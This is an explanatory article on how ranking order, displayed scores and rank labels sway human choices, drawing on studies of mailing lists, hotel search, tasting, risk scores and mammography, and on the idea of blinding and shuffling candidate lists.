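# How scores, rank labels and list order change human choice, and whether AI results should be shown blind and in random order

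## What does a ranked list tell the person choosing from it, and when is its influence a bias?

A candidate list is the set of options that a computer system returns for a person to choose from. Fingerprint databases, face-recognition software, recruitment tools and search engines produce such lists. The system usually puts the option it rates best at the top and often shows a score beside each one. Psychologists, computer scientists and forensic researchers have studied how much the display changes people's choices when the options stay the same. One proposed remedy is to hide the scores and names and show the options in random order.

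Suppose that a recruitment tool has read the applications for an accounting job, and that a recruiter sees these five people on the screen:

| Place on screen | Name | Score out of 100 | Rank label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Ruth Adler | 91 | Recommended |
| Second | Piotr Lis | 88 | 2nd of 5 |
| Third | Grace Mensah | 87 | 3rd of 5 |
| Fourth | Colin Hurst | 74 | 4th of 5 |
| Bottom | Yusuf Demir | 60 | 5th of 5 |

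### Four cues

The recruiter has four cues about each person before opening any applications. Order is the person's place on the screen. The score is the number the system computed. A rank label is a displayed statement of standing, such as "2nd of 5", "top 10%" or "recommended". Identity is who or what an option is or comes from. Here it is a name, and in other settings it might be the AI model that wrote a draft answer.

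Order, score and rank label usually come from the same calculation, but they differ in how much detail they give. By score, Lis and Mensah are one point apart and Hurst is thirteen points behind Mensah, but the labels show each gap as one step. The label "Recommended" separates Adler from everyone else, but her three-point lead is weak support for that distinction. A recruiter who treats Adler's top place, high score and "Recommended" label as three reasons to pick her is counting the same evidence three times.

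Real systems combine these cues differently. US police face-recognition searches typically list candidates with the likeliest first, according to a technical expert's statement on the site of NACDL (2019), the American association of criminal defence lawyers. Each agency's settings determine whether a confidence score appears beside each face. The score may be a percentage, such as 96.03%, or a whole number with no known maximum, such as 535. An analyst can sort faces by the whole number but gets little idea from it of how good the best match is. New York City's rules on hiring software, hosted by American Legal Publishing, treat scores, tags and recommendations as separate forms of output.

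Each cue can have its own effect on the person choosing. A position effect is a change in an option's chance of being chosen that comes only from its place in the list. If more recruiters would invite Demir when his unchanged application was at the top, the difference is a position effect. Part of it may come from examination probability, the chance that a person looks properly at the option in a given place. A recruiter who stops after three files won't read Demir's if it comes later. Part may also come from trust, because people expect the system to put the best option first and take the top place as its judgment of which option is best.

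Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls a later estimate towards it. The economist Jason Collins describes the classic demonstration in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who published it in 1974, rigged a wheel to stop at 10 or 65 and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and people who had seen 65 estimated 45%. A recruiter who sees "60" before rating Demir's application may be influenced in a similar way.

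Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. It can arise from the order, the score or the label. Unlike the other two effects, it can be diagnosed only if we know how accurate the machine is.

### Why ordinary use cannot reveal a position effect

A firm's records would surely show that recruiters invite the top-ranked applicant most often, but this would be almost no evidence of a position effect. The system tries to put the best applicant first, so the records mix the effect of position with the effect of quality. The same is true of other ranked searches. A face recognition test report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) requires an accurate search to return the person's image, preferably first, if that person is in the database. When police laboratories search an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), most hits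 are the top candidate on the list, as Dror and Wertheim (2011) note in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse a kind of model that search and shopping companies use to learn from clicks. It gives each place *k* in the list a number θₖ and each option *d* a number γ_d. The predicted chance of a click is σ(θₖ + γ_d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The predicted clicks depend only on the sum, so if θ rises for one place and γ falls by the same amount for every option that has only ever stood there, they do not change.

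If recruiters open the file of the first applicant, Adler, 50% of the time and that of the second, Lis, 27% of the time, the corresponding sums in that formula are 0 and −1. The two applications could be equally attractive, with second place lowering the sum by one unit, or place could have no effect and Lis's application could be one unit less attractive. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, and a million more views in the same order would fit both just as well. Reversing the order for some recruiters would distinguish them. With Lis's file on top, those recruiters will open it 50% of the time if only place matters, but still 27% of the time if only quality matters.

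So the same option has to appear in more than one place. It doesn't have to appear in every place. Hager and colleagues explain that shared options only need to link the places in a chain, with one option having appeared both first and second, another both second and third, and so on. They also prove that similar options in different places can approximately substitute for identical ones, provided the model treats similar options similarly. Light shuffling can create the chain. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims pair neighbouring search results and toss a coin to decide whether to swap each pair. No result moves more than one place, and varying the pairing from one search to the next links all the places.

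A clearer example comes from their own search engine for academic papers, where users clicked the fifth result in about 5% of searches. When the researchers moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, users clicked it more often than that. Because the fiftieth paper was shown higher in the list, its extra clicks are not evidence that it was better than the fifth.

*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) is a report from a company whose customers search for professionals to contact. When the company randomised part of the order, it found a large position effect, but a much smaller one than it had estimated from its earlier, unrandomised data. Confounding had inflated the earlier estimate, as one would expect when the better options are ranked higher. The company had therefore been giving professionals low on the page too much credit for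 each contact and those near the top too little.

People still respond to quality when a list is shuffled. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018), higher positions still drew more clicks after uniform shuffling, but a position drew 29% more clicks on average when it held the most relevant item.

### When influence is a bias

The discussion so far has been about whether a cue changes the choice. Whether it should is a separate question, and much of the disagreement about ranked lists comes from confusing the two.

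Influence is a bias only if it moves the choice away from what the cue's accuracy justifies. The number on a rigged wheel has no connection with the United Nations, so any influence it has on the answer is a mistake. A score from a tool with a good record should have some influence. Collins compares it to pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from what the three-bedroom house next door sold for. The starting number is informative, and the error would be adjusting too little or too much from it. If applicants who score above 85 do turn out better, the recruiter who ignores the score also makes an error, though it attracts less attention.

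Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, as does *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure them. These definitions make cases easy to count, but they judge each decision by hindsight. A recruiter who always follows a tool that is right nine times in ten will accept wrong advice one time in ten, yet may have no better policy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the definition on related grounds and instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

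Legal texts draw the line elsewhere. The EU's AI Act, in the consolidated wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which it calls automation bias. That phrase covers both habitual reliance, which might do no harm if the system is good, and excessive reliance. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a hiring tool substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone or gives that output more weight than any other criterion. This test does not include accuracy, so it can identify influence but cannot distinguish justified influence from bias.

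Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the Act's definition scientifically simplified and point out that for many decisions it will be difficult or impossible to identify the true, unbiased outcome. An experimenter studying fingerprint matching can plant a print whose source is known, but nobody knows which of five applicants would have made the best accountant, because four of them never do the job.

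Researchers often get round this by assigning the cue at random, so that it carries no information. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a picture of a robber with three candidate faces, which were randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. But the instructions presented the scores as a real algorithm's measure of similarity, so a participant who believed this and favoured the face scored 98 was using the information as described. Collins makes the same criticism of a different experiment, in which researchers overstated an AI system's accuracy to the people using it. Fake scores are a good way to measure how strongly a score influences people, but whether that influence is too strong for a genuine score depends on the genuine score's accuracy, which these experiments don't measure.

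The face experiment has a second limitation. The faces appeared in random order, but the score of 98 always came first, 90 second and 84 third. Because the highest score was always in the first position, both score and position may have contributed to the result.

### Time, ratings and choices

Studies of ranked lists use the word "effect" for different measurements. Some record how long people spend on each option, some ask for a rating, such as how similar two faces look on a scale from 1 to 7, and others record the final choice. A display can change one of these without changing the others.

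Dror and Wertheim separate the decision process, which they track by how long an examiner spends on a comparison, from the decision outcome, which is the examiner's conclusion. Bias can shift the weight an examiner gives to the evidence without shifting it enough to change the conclusion. A slight push towards doubt won't change the outcome when two prints plainly match, but it can when the case is already close. In the recruiter's list, a small boost for whoever is listed higher could easily decide between Lis and Mensah, but it would be very unlikely to get Demir chosen.

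Time spent is the most ambiguous measure, because an examiner who spends less time on the tenth print than on the first may be neglecting the tenth, or may be sensibly putting effort where matches usually turn up. Ratings reflect judgement more directly, but a person can rate one face as the most similar and still decide that none of them is the robber. In the face-recognition experiment, 110 of the 149 participants picked one of the three candidates after seeing the scores, and the rest picked nobody.

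When the task is matching, the final choice can be wrong in two ways. A false identification is declaring a match between two prints or faces that come from different people. A missed identification is failing to declare a match when they come from the same person. Dror and Wertheim count both wrong exclusions and wrong "inconclusive" decisions as misses. A false identification can put an innocent person under suspicion, while a missed one can leave a crime unsolved. A change to the display might reduce one error and increase the other, and a single accuracy figure can obscure this.

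### The proposal and the main objection to it

The remedy has a compact statement in forensic science. Gibb and Riemen, whom *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* quotes, proposed in 2023 "to remove the score and shuffle the candidate list for comparison". The fuller version under test here also hides identities, and it has three parts that an organisation could adopt separately:

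- Score blinding withholds the system's scores and ranks until the person has recorded a judgement, or altogether.
- Identifier blinding withholds who or what an option is or comes from, such as an applicant's name or the model that wrote an answer.
- Randomised display shows the options in an order drawn by chance, usually afresh for each reviewer.

Score blinding and randomised display depend on each other to hide the ranking. A recruiter who sees a shuffled list with scores can work out the ranking from the scores. If the scores are hidden but the recruiter knows that the list runs from best to worst, the order reveals the ranking.

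The main objection to hiding a ranking is that it may be right. Dror and Wertheim thought it would be very simple to give examiners the prints in random order, but "far from clear" that anyone should. A system's ranking of one candidate as likelier than another may be valid and important information, and it may save time by directing effort to the likeliest prints. They wrote that before anyone withholds the ranking, researchers would have to establish whether it affects examiners at all, and whether it is accurate enough to help them despite any bias it brings.

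## How much does being listed first change what people choose?

Dror and Wertheim's question about fingerprint examiners needs its own experiments. The evidence is better for readers, shoppers and voters, because mailing lists, travel sites and ballots reach many people and researchers can change the order without changing the options. People are usually more likely to choose an option when it is listed first. On two mailing lists, being first increased downloads by roughly 30%, even when the order had little or nothing to do with quality. However, the increase disappeared in short lists on one of the two, and in some other settings the last option did best.

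### Two mailing lists for economists

New Economics Papers (NEP) is a free email service that tells economists about new research. An algorithm sorts the new papers by estimated value, and a volunteer editor for each subfield picks out the relevant ones and often reorders them. For *Being in the Right Place* (2013), Novarese and Wilson got permission to change the order. Across 29 subfields, they randomized about a third of the lists before they went out and left the rest unchanged, without telling the subscribers. The 577 lists in the sample had 6,740 entries and drew 36,276 downloads.

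In the lists that kept their usual order, the top paper got 44% more downloads than an average entry. In the shuffled lists, whichever paper came first still got 28% more. So the algorithm and the editors seem to have put better papers on top, but roughly two-thirds of the top paper's advantage came from its position. The second paper also had an advantage under the usual order, but not when the lists were shuffled.

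The 28% is an average over two different situations. Once the order was random, the top place had no detectable advantage in lists of 4 to 11 papers, but it had a large one in lists of 12 or more, where shuffling did not significantly reduce it. List length was not randomized, and busy fields and less choosy editors produce longer lists, so something else about those lists may be partly responsible. Splitting the sample a little differently also leaves a weak top-place effect in the short lists. Papers in short lists got more downloads on average when the order was random, perhaps because subscribers noticed that the order looked wrong and went through the list more carefully.

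The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. Until 2015 it listed them by serial number, which depended on when staff finished checking each paper, so readers had much less reason to expect the best papers first than NEP's subscribers, who had some. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues treated this order as effectively random in *It's Good to Be First*, although it was not an experiment and papers delayed by the checks were more likely to come first. They found no link between a paper's position and signs of its quality, such as a highly cited author, and neither the delay nor the day of submission predicted citations.

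Among 2,110 papers, the first on the list got about 39% more views and 34% more downloads than others that week. In a partly overlapping sample, the first paper got about 31% more citations. (These percentages are converted from log-scale regression coefficients of 0.33, 0.29 and 0.27.) The citation result is the most striking, since citing a paper takes far more commitment than clicking on it, but it is also the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to nearly 70%.

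List order influenced expert readers almost as much as others. Among subscribers with university addresses, the first paper's advantage in views and downloads was only slightly smaller than among all subscribers. The NBER has since started randomizing the order separately for each individual email.

Printed journals show a similar effect. Novarese and Wilson describe a study by Coupé and colleagues of the *European Economic Review*, which switched repeatedly between ordering papers by the editor's choice and alphabetically by author. Papers listed first drew extra citations in both kinds of issue, but the gain was smaller in the alphabetical ones.

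Readers can download as many papers as they like, so the first paper can gain downloads without others losing any, but voters usually have to pick one name. Electoral law often requires officials to order the names on a ballot at random or nearly so, which creates a natural experiment. Novarese and Wilson report in their review that voters tend to favour the candidate listed first. Ho and Imai's 2008 study of California ballots, which the review covers, found a larger effect when there were more candidates, as in the NEP lists. Meredith and Salant's study, also in the review, found that the candidate in the middle of the ballot got fewer votes.

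### The examination model

Why should place matter at all to someone who can see the whole list? The simplest account is that she doesn't look at the whole list. Researchers who study search engines write this as a product of two probabilities:

P(person chooses option *d* in place *k*) = eₖ × a_d

The first term, eₖ, is the examination probability of place *k*. The second, a_d, is the chance that the person chooses option *d* once she has looked at it properly. Hager and colleagues' formula in the previous section adds a term for place to a term for the option, while this one multiplies them, which makes the assumed effect of place easier to see.

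Suppose that people examine the option in first place 90% of the time and the option in fourth place 45% of the time, and that the two are equally good, so 20% of the people who examine each one choose it. People then choose the first option 18% of the time and the fourth 9% of the time, a ratio of 2 to 1. The ratio would be the same for any two equally attractive options in these positions, because their attractiveness (a_d) cancels out. To be chosen as often as the first option, the fourth would have to be twice as attractive, chosen by 40% of the people who examine it.

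A low place therefore hurts a good option more than a poor one. Moving from first to fourth lowers the share of people who choose an option by 9 percentage points if 20% of those who examine it choose it, but by 22.5 points if half do. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* similarly reports that a poor position hurt higher-class hotels more. It combined about a million sessions on the travel site Travelocity with randomised experiments.

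The important assumption is that a_d does not depend on *k*, meaning that once someone has looked at an option, its position in the list has no further effect on her choice.

### Hotels in random order

Expedia, another travel site, made it possible to test that assumption. Over eight months in 2012 and 2013, it showed some customers hotels in its usual order and others in random order, and it later released the records for a data-mining competition. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 of these searches, about a third of which used the random order.

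Customers who saw hotels in random order still clicked more often on those near the top. With price, star rating and other features held constant, a hotel in one of the first five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than one in 21st place or lower. That is a large gap, given that people clicked on only about one listed hotel in 24. For hotels in places 16 to 20, the advantage was 0.8 points.

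Once people had clicked on a hotel, its place in the list made practically no difference to whether they booked it. About 7% of clicks in the shuffled lists led to a booking, and the rate was nearly the same for the top five places as for places 21 and below. The estimate rules out a difference of more than about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. A hotel at the top therefore got more bookings only because more people opened its page, as the examination model predicts.

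In Expedia's usual order, hotels near the top got more clicks, and those clicks were also more likely to end in a booking. The results from the shuffled lists suggest that this higher booking rate came from Expedia putting better hotels near the top, not from a high position making a hotel more appealing to people who had read about it.

The test still falls short of proof. Someone who opens the page of the 25th hotel has probably scrolled past two dozen others and may be keener to book than someone who opens the first, which could hide a real effect of place. Place may also have influenced which hotels customers chose to open among those they had already seen, since the list showed each hotel's price, stars and review score. Expedia also released only searches with at least one click, and it included an unusually high share of searches that ended in a booking. Ursu argues that the comparison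 between places is still valid, but the data leave out customers who looked at a shuffled list and left without clicking.

### Search results and opinions

Eye-tracking measures examination more directly. Feenberg and colleagues mention two such studies, in which people spent equal time on the summaries of the first two search results but then gave disproportionate attention to the first. Under the examination model, two equally good results that people examine equally should be chosen equally often. But search engines normally put the more relevant result first, so people may have favored it because it was more relevant.

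Thorsten Joachims, Bing Pan and colleagues dealt with this problem by showing some people the results in reverse order. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) cites Joachims's work as evidence that people put more trust in higher-ranked results. If that is right, a_d depends on place in the list, at least when someone is deciding which link to open.

Draws and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens after people open the links. In 2015 Epstein and Robertson described a "search engine manipulation effect", in which people without strong views tend to move towards the side of a question that the search results favour. Several studies have found it, on subjects including elections, medical treatment and vaccination. In those studies, however, the favoured side had more results on the first page as well as higher positions. People may have changed their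 minds because they read more on that side, or because they gave extra weight to highly ranked results.

To separate the two explanations, the team recruited people with mild views on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Each of the 364 participants in the final sample saw ten real search results, five supporting each side. Only the order varied, from a well-mixed list to one with a single side in the first five places. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page and rated their attitude on a seven-point scale before and after. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

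Seventy per cent of participants changed their rating by at least a point. But the average change was about the same size whichever order they saw, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were about 8.6 times more likely if the order had no effect than if it had one.

This null result is weaker evidence than it seems because the team, departing from its registered plan, analysed the size of each person's change and ignored its direction. Someone who moved one point in favour of zoos after seeing a list with pro-zoo results on top counts the same as someone who moved one point against zoos after seeing the same list. If most people shift by about a point anyway, an order that only makes one direction more likely can leave the average size unchanged.

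The researchers did find a difference when they looked at direction, in an analysis they had not planned. In the most one-sided lists, people who saw the supporting results first moved 0.50 points towards support on average, and people who saw the opposing results first moved 0.17 points away from it. The order also changed what they read. Supporting pages made up 74% of the pages the first group opened and 32% of those the second group opened. The order had no detectable effect on the attitudes of 77 people who read equally from both sides, though with so few people only a fairly large effect would have shown up.

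The most likely explanation is that the order affects what people read, and what they read persuades them. This fits the examination model well. It also helps explain why a warning about biased rankings weakened the effect when Epstein and colleagues tried it in 2017, since people who saw the warning examined more results.

The participants were probably more thorough than ordinary searchers. About 55% opened the first result and about 15% opened each result from the sixth down, whereas in earlier studies only about 3% opened the tenth. The top results would make up more of what less patient people read. More than half of the sample got the question about obesity, so the study provides little evidence about the other four questions.

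### When people have tried every option

Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, tested whether order affects choice when people try every option. They invited 142 people in Ontario to taste two, three, four or five local wines and name a favourite, but secretly poured each person the same wine every time. If order had no effect, people should have chosen each position equally often.

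Given two wines, people chose the first about 70% of the time. In longer sequences, they also chose the first more often than the second or third. When there were four or five samples, people who knew about wine also favored the last one, which is called a recency effect. People who knew less favored only the first.

The researchers' explanation is that tasters keep a current favourite and compare each new wine with it. Suppose that the newcomer wins 30% of these contests. The first of three wines then has to survive two of them, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, while the third has to win only one. Working this through for each number of wines gives the following chances of ending up as the favourite:

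| Wines tasted | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 70% | 30% | | | |
| Three | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| Four | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| Five | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

The researchers fit their data almost perfectly with a single rule, in which the favourite's edge grows when a later wine takes the lead. This rule produces an advantage for both early and late wines. The researchers suggest that novices showed no recency effect because they compared the wines less persistently, but this is speculative, since there were no more than two dozen experts or novices at each sequence length.

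In real tastings, the last item can have the advantage. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) analysed records of 136 tastings, each with seven whiskies. People rated the last whisky highest and voted it their favourite more often than the others. Stronger whiskies tended to come later, but the pattern held after the team adjusted for strength and age. Nobody had randomised the order, so the later whiskies may still have been better in some way the records don't show.

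Expert judges can instead favour the first option they try. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found this bias in the technical challenge of the television competition *The Great British Bake Off*, in which the judges taste blind, and in other English-speaking versions of the show.

Position can therefore affect people's choices even when they have fully examined every option. But all three of these cases involve tasting, where people compare a new sample with their memory of an earlier one, and the wine drinkers were choosing between identical samples. Expedia's customers could go back and compare prices, and their choices after clicking showed no sign of such an effect. A recruiter who can open two applications side by side is in some ways more like the hotel customer, but one who interviews five people over a week is more like the wine taster.

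### Telling the explanations apart

The examination model doesn't explain why people look less at options lower in a list. They may stop once they find something good enough, which economists call satisficing, or get tired, or trust the ranker and expect the lower options to be worse. Memory could also give the top options an advantage even if people examine every option equally, if they then return to the ones they remember best.

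Readers' trust that the best papers come first is a plausible reason for the effect of list order, but it cannot be the only one. Secretly shuffling a list doesn't remove that trust, because an NEP subscriber who expects the best papers first will still expect them there. Novarese and Wilson used the rest of the list to test this explanation. If people relied only on order as a sign of quality, downloads should fall or stay level down the list. In the long lists, however, the last paper got more downloads than the one above it and more than the average paper. The NBER's readers also favoured the first paper, although its position reflected little more than when the paperwork was finished.

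Ursu directly tested whether trust in the ranking explains the effect of position. Expedia sometimes inserted an advertisement for an unnamed discount hotel at fixed places in the list, such as the fifth. The advertisement pushed the next hotel down the page without changing its rank among the other hotels, so customers who trusted the ranking had no reason to think worse of it. They still became less likely to click on it. Ursu concluded that a low position reduces clicks because the hotel takes more effort to reach. She estimated the average position effect at $2.64, whereas one earlier study without randomised order had put it as high as $35. Her test shows that effort matters even when expectations are held fixed, but it doesn't rule out that expectations matter too. The advertisement might also have drawn some attention away from the hotel below it.

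The last paper's advantage is also hard to explain by tiredness or early stopping, since both should leave the bottom of the list worst off. Either explanation could still hold if some readers start from the bottom, as Novarese and Wilson acknowledge. The two can be told apart by what happens after a good first option. Readers who stop when satisfied should be less likely to reach the second paper if the first is excellent, whereas the first paper's quality should make no difference to readers who merely get tired. Feenberg and colleagues found that the second NBER paper did get fewer downloads when the first had a star author. This is a clever test, but there were only five such weeks.

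They favour an explanation they call skimming, in which busy readers concentrate on a few prominent positions. Being last on the NBER list raised a paper's views by about 10% and its downloads by 17%, and the first paper's advantage seemed smaller in July and August, when academics may have more time. Another possible explanation is that readers remember the papers at both ends of a list better, particularly when the list is long. Novarese and Wilson think this fits their results. Their results might also fit a switch to cruder rules of thumb, because in their long lists the title was the only part of a paper's description that predicted downloads, as if readers had given up on the abstracts.

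Neither mailing-list study recorded what each reader looked at, so neither can distinguish the effects of skimming from those of memory. An eye-tracking study with a shuffled list could make that distinction, because it would show whether the people who ignored the seventh paper had seen it.

### Where first place is not best

*The Impact of Position and Contrast Effects in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a randomised field experiment in online shopping. The researchers placed one relevant product at different positions in a list of recommendations. It got a higher click rate in second and third place than in first. They also surrounded it with either other relevant products or irrelevant ones. Irrelevant neighbours raised its click rate but lowered clicks on the list as a whole.

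The second result is a problem for the examination model, because a_d does not depend on the other options on the list. An option's appeal can depend on the options around it. A shopper who sees one sensible suggestion among four odd ones may click on it partly because the others are odd.

The best position also varies with the kind of display. According to the review *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, dishes do well at the beginning or end of a menu, while people prefer the middle when they guess on multiple-choice tests or reach for a bottle on a supermarket shelf. On ballots, the first position is best. Novarese and Wilson describe an eye-tracking experiment in which people looked at and chose snacks more often when they were in the top left corner or the middle of a grid. It is clear which position is first in a column of names, but for a page of faces in rows, someone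 would have to find out where people look.

According to its abstract, *The Immunity of Users' Item Selection from Serial Position Effects* (2021), a workshop paper, tested whether the order of the facts shown about each recommended item affects which item people choose. For a hotel, that would mean listing the price before or after the location. The order did not affect people's choices, because they looked for the facts they cared about wherever those appeared. This finding is useful for designing a candidate's summary page. The paper concludes that choosing from a list of recommendations is immune to serial position effects, which appears to contradict most of the evidence in this section. But the experiment didn't move the items, so it can't show whether an item does better at the top of the list.

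## Do displayed scores and rank labels pull people's judgements towards them?

In Expedia's shuffled lists, a hotel's position made almost no difference to bookings once a customer had opened its page. A score can influence people for longer because they still see it while judging the option. When researchers changed only the displayed number, people's estimates usually moved towards it, often by a third to a half of the gap between the high and low versions. Experienced professionals' estimates moved too, although in some studies less than beginners' did. In one trial, however, researchers moved freely away from scores they themselves had given.

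### Measuring the pull of a number

In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, people first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated it by moving up or down from that number. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the number's effect on their estimates.

The anchoring index expresses such a result as a fraction:

anchoring index = difference in estimates ÷ difference in anchors

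The anchoring index is the difference between two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. In the wheel experiment, anchors of 10 and 65 led to median estimates of 25 and 45, so the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. In 1987 Northcraft and Neale had estate agents inspect a house and read a booklet with either a high or a low asking price. The agents' valuations had an index of 0.41, and those of business students with no experience of property had an index of 0.48. An asking price is some evidence of a house's value, so part of its influence may have been sensible.

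The index compares groups. For a single person who gives an estimate, sees some advice and then revises, researchers use another fraction:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose a recruiter rates Demir's application 80, sees the system's score of 60 and lowers her rating to 72. Her weight of advice is (72 − 80) ÷ (60 − 80) = 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the score and 1 if she had adopted it.

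If everyone moves the same fraction *w* of the way towards whatever number they see, two groups who would otherwise have given the same estimates will end up *w* times the anchor gap apart, so the anchoring index is also *w*. The two fractions differ when people dismiss a number that is far from their own.

The anchoring index suits experiments in which people see the number before forming an opinion, and it requires the researcher to give different numbers to different groups. Weight of advice works with a system's real scores, but each person must record a judgement before seeing them. Some people would revise their judgement after any second look, so a careful study includes a group that looks again without advice. Weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. Neither measure suits categories or yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two faces match. For these,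 researchers count how often people's final answers agree with the machine's.

*Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2023) lists psychologists' four main explanations of anchoring. The first, from Tversky and Kahneman, is that people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon. The second is that the number brings similar quantities to mind. The third is that people ask whether the number could be right and think mostly of reasons why it could. The fourth is that the number changes how people use the scale without changing what they think of the option. The last two have different consequences for a recruiter. If she looks for reasons why Demir deserves a 60, she'll notice different things in his application, but if she only uses the scale differently, she may write down a lower number and still invite him.

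Oezcelik and Tolksdorf's experiment shows that a non-numerical anchor can shift people's ratings. Their 246 participants saw a slider with a marked range and estimated a "quality" that could lie anywhere in that range. The researchers paid them for accuracy, so the best answer was always the middle. Some participants also saw a suggested rating at the very top or bottom of the slider, which was useless because it was always outside the range. The high suggestion raised their ratings, but the low one had no effect compared with no suggestion. Seeing the average of a group's ratings from the previous round also raised ratings, mainly when that average was high. A row of stars or a coloured bar could presumably influence people in the same way.

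### Two experiments with a crime-prediction score

The computer scientists Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo studied anchoring with COMPAS, a program that many American state courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The results of their two experiments seem to contradict each other.

In the first, 225 online workers read profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida, gave each one a risk score and predicted whether that person would commit another crime within two years. A third saw only the profiles, a third also saw the genuine COMPAS score, and the rest saw the profiles and the score with a warning that some studies had questioned how the program classifies minority offenders. The predictions were right 54.2% of the time without the score, 51.0% with it and 53.5% with the score and the warning. The differences were not statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right 65.0%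 of the time.

In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo showed one group each defendant's score lowered by three points and another group the score raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. The group that saw lowered scores gave the defendants an average risk score of 3.88, and the group that saw raised scores gave the same defendants an average of 5.96.

Vaccaro and Waldo report an average anchoring index of 0.57. The overall averages suggest an index of only 0.35 (a 2.08-point gap between the groups divided by a six-point gap between the anchors). The anchors were closer together for defendants near the ends of the scale, because a score of 9, for example, could rise only to 10, but this may not explain the whole difference. Even 0.35 is close to the index from the wheel experiment.

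The results are compatible because the first experiment counted correct yes-or-no predictions and the second measured how far the ratings moved. Take a participant who would have rated a defendant 5 and who moves 35% of the way towards any score she sees:

| Score on the screen | Her rating |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| 6 (genuine) | 5.35 |
| 3 (lowered) | 4.3 |
| 9 (raised) | 6.4 |

The genuine score moves her rating by about a third of a point, which will rarely turn a "no" into a "yes". The altered scores put the two groups 2.1 points apart, almost exactly the gap Vaccaro and Waldo observed. Genuine scores also raise some ratings and lower others, so they can make some predictions right and others wrong without changing the total number correct by much. Finding no effect on accuracy therefore doesn't show that people ignored the score. When asked, some people said they had ignored it, and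 others said they had used it as a starting point or to check their own view.

Oddly, people didn't become more accurate when they had a tool that was about 11 percentage points more accurate than they were. Vaccaro and Waldo suggest that people and the program judge defendants too similarly for the combination to add much, but that doesn't explain why people who saw the score stayed so far below the program's 65% accuracy. With 75 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

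The warning may have failed for a similar reason. Vaccaro and Waldo tested it with genuine scores, which were often right, and a warning has more to correct when the advice is systematically wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes three experiments in which people sorted made-up tissue samples with help from a biased AI system, and concludes that warnings reduced how much of the bias they took on.

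### Predicted ratings

Most of those online workers probably knew little about reoffending, so they had some reason to be guided by the score. But predicted ratings can also influence people's judgements of things they should know, such as whether they enjoyed a television programme they have just watched. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports three laboratory experiments, two of which used television programmes. Participants rated the programmes directly after watching, and their ratings shifted towards the altered predictions. The same team later wrote in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences* that recommendations significantly influence both the ratings people give and their economic behaviour.

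Before a viewer watches a programme, a good prediction of her taste is useful to her. Afterwards it adds very little to what she has just seen, so its influence on her rating is harder to defend than the influence of a risk score. This influence also makes the recommender look more accurate than it is if the company that runs it checks predictions against ratings people gave after seeing those predictions.

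*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by the same team, compared ways of displaying the prediction. Graphical displays produced less bias than numbers, but no design removed it. This was partly because of what psychologists call scale compatibility, meaning that a number influences people more when they have to answer on the same scale. A recruiter who sees "91" and must give her own mark out of 100 can use that number directly. She would have to work harder to turn a bar into a mark, or a mark into a decision about whom to invite.

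### Radiologists who see a wrong answer

Radiologists train for years to judge images for themselves. They rate each mammogram, or breast X-ray, using the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

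| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

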